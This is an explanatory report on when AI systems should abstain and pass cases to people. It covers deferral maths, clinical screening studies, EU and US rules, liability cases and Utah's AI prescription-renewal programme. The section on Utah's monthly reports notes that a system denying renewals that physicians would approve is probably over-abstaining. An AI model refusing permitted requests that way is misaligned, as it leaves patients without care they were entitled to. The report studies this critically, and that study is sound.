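Abstaining reduces errors only if whoever takes over a case does better on it than the system would have done. Selective risk cannot show this because it covers only the cases that the system answers. If the system answers a share $c$ of cases with selective risk $r$, and people get a share $h$ of the remaining cases wrong, the error rate of the whole process is

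$$R = c\,r + (1-c)\,h.$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system answers the 600 most reliable cases with 6 errors and passes the other 400 to people. If people err on 5% of those 400, they make 20 errors and the whole process makes 26, compared with 76 if the system answered everything. If they err on 15%, the total is 66. At 20% it is 86, so the process does worse than a system that never abstains. The break-even error rate is 17.5%, because the system would get 70 of the 400 cases wrong if it answered them.

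The best threshold also depends on who receives the cases. The table compares referring 400 cases to people with referring only the 100 hardest, assuming that people are equally accurate on both groups.

| People's error rate | Total errors if they take 400 cases | Total errors if they take 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 41 |
| 15% | 66 | 51 |
| 20% | 86 | 56 |

The more cautious threshold is better only if reviewers err on fewer than 10% of the 300 cases in the middle group, where the system is 90% reliable. Chow's rule gives the same result if the cost of an abstention includes the reviewers' mistakes. If an error costs $C$, reviewers err at rate $h$, and delay and staff time cost $w$ per case, an abstention costs $d=hC+w$ and the threshold becomes $1-h-w/C$. If reviewers err on 15% of cases and $w$ is zero, the system should answer whenever it is at least 85% sure.

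A reviewer's average accuracy can be misleading here. A clinician who errs on 5% of all cases might err on 1% of the 600 easy ones and 11% of the other 400. The whole process would then make 50 errors, as many as the clinician would make alone, so the system would save the clinician time without making patients safer.

### Comparing the system with the person

Learning to defer is a method for choosing which cases to pass on by comparing the system with the person who would receive them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their model adapted to a particular decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses, and at each rate of deferral it was more accurate than a model that abstained without considering who would take over.

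Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which rule minimises the combined errors of the system and the expert. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the system's best answer to case $x$ is right, and $q(x)$ the chance that the expert's answer is right. The system should pass on the case when

$$q(x)\ge p(x).$$

If consulting the expert has a cost, $q(x)$ must exceed $p(x)$ by at least that cost divided by the cost of an error.

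The decision to pass on a case should depend on how likely the specialist is to be right, as well as on the system's own confidence. Even if the system is 95% likely to be right, a specialist who is 99% likely to be right should take the case, unless the specialist's time costs more than 4% of the cost of an error. The specialist may also know things that the system does not, such as how the patient looks and sounds.

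Passing cases to people helps most when people and the system make different mistakes. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at detecting early liver fibrosis. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), people and an AI model looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs. Individual people were 96.1% accurate and the model was 97.2% accurate, but choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 99.4%.

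Mozannar and Sontag show that estimating $p$ and $q$ separately and then comparing them can fail when the model is too simple to handle every kind of case. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and a model trained to fit both groups does badly on both. If the model and the deferral rule are trained together, the model can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But such a model may be poor at the cases it normally defers, so a short-staffed clinic could not safely let it handle them.

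### From past scans to a clinical trial

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) was an early test of deferral on clinical data. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes it as an addition to an existing diagnostic AI. For each past case, it needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading and whether the disease was present. A few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC learns at which scores the AI is more accurate than clinicians. It accepts the AI's diagnosis when the score is very low or very high and passes the cases in between to a clinician.

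On a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with common clinical practice, without missing any true positives. In simulations, it reduced the number of cases that clinicians had to read by two thirds. A hospital could also audit CoDoC's rule easily by publishing the range of scores that go to a clinician and checking the log against it. But the research used only historical data, and no clinician made a decision after CoDoC had deferred.

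A later Dutch study used the AI's uncertainty to divide the work. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied the method to 41,469 past screening exams, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI decided alone on the 38% of exams where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. This process found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recalled about the same number of women for further tests. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so the AI would refer their exams to radiologists more often.

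A prospective Spanish trial has since tested a similar division of labour in actual screening. The AI sorted exams by cancer risk rather than by its own uncertainty, and no radiologist read those it classified as low-risk. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read about a third of all exams. The trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer, reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that this increase was within its acceptable margin. Both increases came from conventional digital mammography, while detection and recalls remained stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

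### How clinicians decide after an abstention

Studies of past cases usually assume that people decide the same way after an AI abstains as they would without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions based on 45 real hospital cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these, or none.

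Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm. On the conditions where the AI made such predictions, clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the predictions reduced this to 50%.

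Withholding the predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy. It also shifted clinicians' mistakes toward undertreatment, as they failed to treat conditions that needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without AI. This effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, so an error count alone could understate the harm.

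One possible explanation is that clinicians took the AI's silence as a sign that the condition was absent. If so, they did this despite having to confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The experiment was also unusually favourable to abstention. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the AI withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would have to choose without knowing the diagnosis.

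How well a reviewer handles a deferred case also depends on what the reviewer sees. Bondi and colleagues showed people 80 wildlife photographs on which an AI had deferred, and varied whether they were told of the deferral and whether they saw the AI's prediction. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them, so its predictions were no better than chance.

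*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong et al., 2025) describes a different approach, in which a language model passes uncertain medical reports to people along with guidance. The paper reports promising results from a pilot study. The two approaches are compatible if the guidance explains why the system abstained without suggesting an answer. For example, a physician who receives a prescription renewal could learn that the latest kidney test is missing without seeing the system's tentative decision.

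### Effects on later advice

Abstention can also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 online participants who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session. The researchers told this group that the AI gave advice when it judged its input beneficial. Both groups received advice under the same rules on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often participants switched to the recommended option.

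| Participants | Advice every time | Advice with abstentions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The decrease among the less confident participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. If each group had the same mix of the two kinds of participant as the whole sample, average acceptance would be about 64% with or without abstentions. A trial that reported only the average would therefore have found no effect.

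Among the confident participants, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. When their first choice was wrong, those who received constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later. With abstentions, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Confident participants also reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the statistical analysis the lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increased acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

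The AI's advice was always sound in this experiment, so following it did no harm. A doctor who becomes more willing to follow a real system will also follow more of its mistakes. The participants were not professionals and the session lasted about 15 minutes, so the effect may not hold in clinics and is worth testing there.

### When the reviewer should say "I don't know"

A person who takes over a case may also need to abstain, for instance by asking a specialist. Access to AI answers can make people much less willing to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six difficult questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

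In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the later conditions without payment for accuracy, participants got 27.5% of questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with access to AI when no money was at stake.

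Financial incentives only slightly increased how often participants with AI declined to answer. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while those without AI declined 41%. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Marcoccia and colleagues caution that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right. Still, a system's answers are least reliable in the cases it abstains on. This is another reason not to show the reviewer a tentative answer, and to let the reviewer mark a case as unresolved. It also means that a reviewer who consults another chatbot may lose the benefit of the first system's abstention.

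### Workload and delay

Suppose the example's 1,000 cases arrive every day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each case on which the system abstains. Reviewing 400 cases takes about 33 hours, or nearly five people working seven-hour days, while reviewing 100 takes about eight hours. If the staff can review only 350 of the 400, the backlog grows by 50 cases a day. After 20 working days, a new case waits nearly three days for review. If reviewers hurry to keep up and their error rate rises from 15% to 20%, the process makes more errors than a system that never abstains.

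The share of cases that a system handles alone can overstate the time it saves, because the remaining cases are often harder. For example, if radiologists would have spent 30 seconds on each exam that the Dutch AI handled alone and a minute on each of the others, removing those 38% of exams would save only about 23% of the reading time.

Later steps can take more time than the AI saves. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the effect for Norway's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Replacing one of them with AI would save about 3.3 person-years a year, or 4.5% of the total workload of radiologists at the breast centres. The estimate assumes that a reading takes one minute and a recall takes an hour. But if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional recalls would take 4.6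 person-years. A relative increase of 14.8%, as in the Spanish trial, would take about 0.9 person-years and leave most of the saving.

Extra reviews can also be quick. In the GEMINI study (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), an AI flagged 1,345 exams, or 12.4%, for additional human review. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading. Together, the reviews led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. A stricter setting would have flagged 896 exams and found ten of the 11 cancers. Reviewers dismissed more than half of the flagged exams after looking at earlier mammograms, which the AI could not use.

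A deployer can reduce delay by sending each case to the right place. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes between asking for more information about the patient and transferring the case to a clinician. If a prescription renewal lacks only the patient's current dose, asking the patient may resolve it without taking a physician's time. The deployer can also put urgent cases first. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a Californian workflow that gives the highest-risk women faster access to diagnostic imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy.

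### Loss of skill

People who see only the cases that a system passes to them may lose skills they need, but there is little direct evidence of this. Marcoccia and colleagues cite several studies of deskilling, a loss of ability among people who rely on AI, but reviewers of abstained cases are in a different position because they still have to make the decisions themselves.

The mix of cases that radiologists see does change. In the Spanish trial, about one in 50 of the exams that radiologists read led to the detection of a cancer, compared with about one in 160 under ordinary screening. Seeing fewer normal exams could weaken a radiologist's sense of what is normal and lead to more recalls, although the trial's results do not show whether this happened. Concentrating on difficult exams could also make radiologists better at reading them.

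A change in either direction can make the deferral rule outdated, the problem *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. In the example, if people err on 5% of the 300 middle cases, deferring those cases avoids 15 errors. If their error rate rises to 15%, deferring them adds 15 errors, even though the system and its threshold have not changed.

As a precaution, the deployer can give reviewers a random sample of the cases the system would answer confidently, without telling them which ones these are. The reviewers would keep practising on ordinary cases, and the deployer could compare their accuracy with the system's across the full range of cases. This adds work, so the sample has to be small enough not to create a backlog.

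### Measuring whether the handoff works

To show that a handoff reduces errors, a deployer needs the error rates of the reviewers and the system on the cases handed off. The system should therefore log the answer it would have given and hide it from the reviewer. Someone must then establish the right answer independently, for example from a biopsy or a later test, because the reviewer and the system may agree and both be wrong.

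This takes a fairly large sample. In the example, if reviewers made 60 errors on 400 cases, their observed error rate would be 15%, below the break-even point of 17.5%. But the upper 95% confidence bound would be about 18%, so the deployer could not rule out that the handoff made things worse. About 700 cases with the same observed error rate would be enough to rule this out, if the system's own error rate on such cases is already known.

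The reviewers should work under normal conditions, with the actual abstention message, caseload and staffing. Randomly assigning some cases to review without AI involvement would show whether the message itself changes decisions. The deployer should count missed and needless treatments separately, because Jabbour and colleagues found that abstention can increase one kind of error even as it improves overall accuracy. The deployer should also break down results by patient group and reviewer experience.

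The deployer also has to measure the time from abstention to a final decision, including the longest waits and the cases that nobody resolves. It should record any harm that occurs while people wait, and how often reviewers pass cases on again. It must repeat these measurements when the model, the threshold, the staff or the caseload changes. If nobody follows up the cases the system passes on, the deployer can show that the system makes fewer errors but cannot claim that the service has become safer.

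## What laws, regulators and deployed systems already require

Neither US federal guidance on AI nor the EU's AI Act requires AI systems in general to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Both call on developers to plan for the limits of their systems, but they leave others to decide when a system should abstain, what error rate is acceptable and how the handoff should work. Firmer duties apply to particular products, such as driverless vehicles that must stop safely when they reach the limits of their design. Courts can also hold a deployer liable for a wrong answer or for leaving someone without help, but only after the harm has happened.

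### Knowledge limits in US guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical guidance but does not regulate AI companies, has come closest to stating a general rule. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes a "knowledge limits" principle, under which a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

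A system can reach its limits when an input is outside its domain, such as when a bird classifier receives a picture of an apple. It can also reach them when its confidence falls below an internal threshold, such as when a picture of a bird is too blurry. For the blurry picture, Phillips and colleagues suggest that the system reply that it found a bird but the image quality is too low to identify it. The user then knows to take another photograph.

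The principle does not specify how much confidence is enough or who should take the case next. Phillips and colleagues also state that their principles do not cover how people use a deployed system, so a hospital could follow them and still have nobody to read the blurry scans.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, covers deployment. It recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output. They should also show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A system could fail safely by abstaining, for example, or by switching to a simpler backup. But each organisation sets its own tolerance, so two hospitals could both follow the framework while one accepts an error rate of 0.1%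 and the other 5%. NIST is now revising the framework.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It is binding, unlike NIST's framework. Its strictest requirements cover high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, credit, employment and policing.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. The article does not require the system to stop itself. Overseers can override only the errors they notice, whereas a system that abstains also draws their attention to cases that would otherwise look routine.

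Article 14 allows providers to build safeguards into the system, in proportion to its risks and autonomy. A provider could therefore use abstention to comply, and a regulator could reasonably expect abstention from a system that acts faster than anyone can intervene.

One paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This closely resembles the evidence view, because even a match with 99.9% confidence is not enough on its own. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

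The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Technical solutions for robustness "may include" backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require them. It also does not mention coverage, so a provider could declare 99% accuracy among answered cases without stating there that the system answers only 60% of cases. A hospital comparing this system with one that answers every case with 97% accuracy could easily choose the wrong one.

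The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission has requested standards on subjects including human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, the bodies had published one on quality management, but those on human oversight and risk management were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The quality management standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

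DIN's draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on several problems that determine whether a handoff works: how quickly a person must react, what to do when overseers are overloaded, cases in which nobody could intervene in time, testing for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and moving the system to a safe state. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, so its wording may still change.

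Late standards are also one reason the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product law, which covers many medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

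A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. It also matters whether a change to the abstention threshold counts as "significant". Lowering a threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 changes one number in the software, but in the earlier example it would let the system answer 300 more cases in every 1,000 and make 30 more errors.

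### Liability for answers, silence and failed handoffs

Liability law applies whether or not a regulator has required abstention. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A famous American test of reasonable care closely resembles Chow's rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by its size, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is careless when

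$$B < P\,L.$$

If the precaution is to abstain, $B$ is the cost of abstaining and $P$ is the chance that the answer is wrong. In the renewal example, where a referral costs 5 and a wrong renewal costs 100, it would be careless to answer a case with a 10% chance of error but reasonable to answer one with a 1% chance. Courts seldom calculate this literally, and in medicine they give great weight to what competent professionals do. But the test suggests that needless abstention can be unreasonable too.

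In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who was refused a bereavement fare after relying on its chatbot's incorrect advice. The airline suggested it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The sum was small and the decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply easily to a health service's chatbot.

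Silence is harder to sue over because the common law usually imposes no duty to help a stranger. This changes once an organisation takes on someone's case. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after it accepted an emergency call for a woman with asthma and arrived late without a good reason. If the service had been honest about the delay, her doctor would have had her driven to hospital. An AI system that accepts a renewal request and then leaves it in a queue could put a patient in a similar position. The deployer has a better defence if the system declines at once and tells the patient where to go instead.

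A failed handoff can create liability even if the abstention was sensible. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable for the misleading information. A chatbot's message that "a physician will review your request" could be just as misleading if it omits that the review takes a week or that the patient should seek urgent care if symptoms get worse.

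The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A sepsis alarm that abstains on a deteriorating patient could therefore be defective for staying silent, like a smoke detector that does not sound. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a breach of Article 14 or 15 could trigger that presumption.

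The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who receives a wrong debt notice would have to rely on administrative law, data protection law or negligence. In the United States, courts disagree about when software counts as a product. When it does, a claimant in many states would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An obvious alternative is the same system with a stricter threshold, though the manufacturer could reply that this would have harmed other patients by making them wait.

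### Why the overseer may bear the blame

Human oversight can shift blame for an automated system's failure onto a person who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. When it identified an emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which left no time to act. The investigators named the driver's looking at a phone as the main cause, but they also faulted Uber's safety procedures and its supervision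 of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

A physician who approves AI-generated renewals is in a better position than that driver, because the case can wait. But the physician signs each decision under their own licence, while the company may control how many cases they review, how long they have for each and what they see on the screen. Because the physician can override an output, it is also easier to argue after a mistake that they should have done so. That argument is unfair if the design of the review made the mistake likely, and experiments have found that clinicians decide less accurately after seeing a wrong prediction. A physician who is sued would need records of the workload and the information supplied, which the company usually holds.

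No reported judgment yet appears to settle whether a deployer is negligent when its system abstains on a case it would have got right, or whether following a published threshold is evidence of reasonable care. It is also unclear how a court would divide blame between a reviewer who hurried and a company that sent too many cases. The older cases on ambulances and waiting times suggest that abstaining will not end the deployer's responsibility, but a court could distinguish them because they concerned human staff.

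### A retinopathy test that rejects poor images

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It analyses photographs of the eye and gives a result without a specialist, so a primary care clinic can use it. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a new category for it, retinal diagnostic software. The system reports that it detected more than mild retinopathy, reports that it did not, or abstains because the images are not good enough.

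The main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and specialist readers reached a diagnosis for 852 of them. The AI gave a result for 819 of those 852, or 96%, according to the University of Iowa (2018).

| Specialist readers' diagnosis | AI detected disease | AI did not detect disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

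Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the AI detected, was 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly cleared, was 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The published estimates, 87.2% and 90.7%, differ slightly because the researchers adjusted for recruiting extra high-risk people.

Neither figure includes the 33 people without a usable result. If all 33 had the disease, counting them as missed cases would lower sensitivity to 75%, while counting them as referrals, because people with unusable images should see a specialist, would raise it to 89%. Counting them as referrals is fair only if they do see a specialist, since the disease is still missed in practice when someone is sent home with a letter and never acts on it.

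The trial set targets in advance of more than 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and both results exceeded them. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. Under the guarantee view, a test of the interval's lower limit against the target would have failed. The interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, was entirely above its target.

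IDx-DR abstains when images are poor. Operators can often solve this by retaking them, after dilating the pupils if necessary. Abstention does little about disease the system misses in clear images. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy. Clinics can limit the harm from missed disease by screening people again, usually after a year.

A later version answered slightly fewer people and was slightly more accurate. Innolitics's (2022) summary of the FDA clearance reports a retrospective comparison on 850 participants from the same trial. Sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%, while the share with a usable result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%. These percentages correspond to ten fewer usable results, with five fewer errors and five fewer correct results. The two accuracy figures alone would make the new version look better in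 every respect.

### Breast screening with labels only on confident cases

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed an AI system in routine breast screening at 12 sites. The system labelled an exam "normal" when it was highly confident that there was no cancer. When it was highly confident of a suspicious finding, it raised an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the exam unsuspicious. It did not label the exams in between. Two radiologists read every exam, as is standard in German screening.

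In the study, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI's support to read the exams of 260,739 women, and neither used it for a comparison group of 201,079.

| Result per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, and the recall rate was no worse. At the raw rates, screening 100,000 women with AI would find about 100 more cancers and recall about 90 fewer women than screening without it.

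The system labelled about 57% of exams normal. The alert appeared on about 1.5% of the exams in the AI group and led radiologists to 204 cancers that they might otherwise have missed. Radiologists sent some of the exams labelled normal for further discussion despite the label, and found 20 cancers that would have been missed if the system had closed those cases without a human reading.

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI, and they used it more often for exams that it labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but other differences between the groups may remain. They did not yet have results on cancers that appear between screenings, which would show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

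Abstention adds little burden in this design because an unlabelled exam gets the same two readings as it would without AI. No patient waits in an additional queue, and clinics do not need new staff for the hard cases. However, the system saves less labour than the Spanish and Dutch approaches, in which no radiologist reads the exams that the AI clears.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's agreement with Doctronic expands an AI system's authority in stages. The system may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board. About 190 medications are eligible, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes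 and thyroid disease, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026).

The system must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside established guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also request a physician at any time. Clinical complexity, like the "clinical uncertainty" in Doctronic's public description, is hard for an auditor to check unless the company defines it by specific facts, such as how many other drugs the patient takes.

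Human review loosens over three phases. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, gives the number of patients in the first two.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | A random sample of the system's decisions |

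Other accounts differ on the first phase. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Hooper Lundy describe a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. If there were 20 classes, that would be 5,000 prescriptions instead of roughly 250. Under either count, reaching the number is not enough to move to the second phase, because the state's letter also requires "consistent safety."

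A sample of 250 renewals can support only a modest safety claim. If physicians found no errors in the sample, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate would be 1.2%. With two errors, it would be 2.5%. After 1,250 renewals without an error, the bound would fall to 0.24%, but a harm that occurs once in 10,000 renewals would still have had only about a 12% chance of appearing. The random sample in the third phase is therefore important, and it can reveal confident mistakes that no escalation trigger would catch.

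The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company's safety protocol binding and requires written approval from the office's director for any change to it. Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests the system accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. The physician agreement rate for denials can reveal over-abstention. If physicians would have approved 80 of 100 denied requests, the system is probably too cautious. The required monthly figures do not include how long patients wait after a denial, although the office can request other information.

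The agreement lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time. It waives certain state rules for Doctronic, but patients and others who suffer harm can still seek any legal remedy against the company. Doctronic promises to cover claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from its work. The agreement does not settle how responsibility would be divided between Doctronic and a physician who approved a harmful renewal.

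Axios reported that patients whom the system turned down could get a code for a free video consultation with a doctor. When the reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system denied the request and transferred the case to a video chat.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) nevertheless urged the state in April to suspend the programme. It argued that patients who renew a drug repeatedly without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Escalation may not prevent this, because a renewal can look routine and satisfy every rule while a better drug is available. The Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend the programme because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that patients must see a physician at regular intervals. The first reason will weaken in the second phase, when physicians review each renewal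 only after the system issues it, and will no longer apply in the third, when they check only a random sample.

About three months after the launch, the programme was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at most when the system disagreed with clinicians. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

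In May, the state also considered whether the system should have to consult a patient's health record before renewing a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of such access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. This is a practical version of the dispute over the evidence view. Requiring the record could prevent some dangerous renewals, but it would exclude patients whose records the system cannot reach, some of whom may have turned to the system because they have no regular doctor.

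### What the deployments fix in advance

All three deployments restrict the task before the system receives a case and have a procedure for cases it does not answer. They differ more in how they limit errors.

| | Retinopathy test | PRAIM screening | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Diabetic patients without a prior retinopathy diagnosis | Women in routine breast screening | Short renewals of about 190 drugs |
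| Evidence on errors | Trial with targets for sensitivity and specificity | Comparison with ordinary double reading | Physician review in three phases |
| Cases without an answer | New photographs, then a specialist | Two radiologists, as usual | A physician |
| Main uncertainty | Whether referred patients see a specialist | Cancers that everyone missed | Waiting times and rare harms |

The retinopathy test has the clearest error targets, but they apply only to people who receive a result. PRAIM measured the combined performance of the AI and the radiologists, which is closer to what patients need to know. Utah collects information on approvals and denials and can keep the system under full review if the results are poor.

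The published accounts of these deployments do not give a coverage floor. The retinopathy test could become more accurate by rejecting more images, and Doctronic's system could make fewer errors by sending more patients to a video consultation. PRAIM needs a floor less while two radiologists read every exam. A clinic that used the same labels to employ fewer radiologists would need one, because a smaller staff would then have to read every exam without a label.

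## How a requirement could be written and tested

To require abstention, a regulator has to specify in advance which cases the system may handle, when it must stop, how many errors are tolerable and who takes over. Otherwise, the deployer could decide these things after something goes wrong. The test then has to show that the system abstains when it should and still answers often enough to be worth using. Prescription renewals are a convenient example because the system only needs to be able to approve a renewal or pass it to a clinician.

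### Model clauses for prescription renewals

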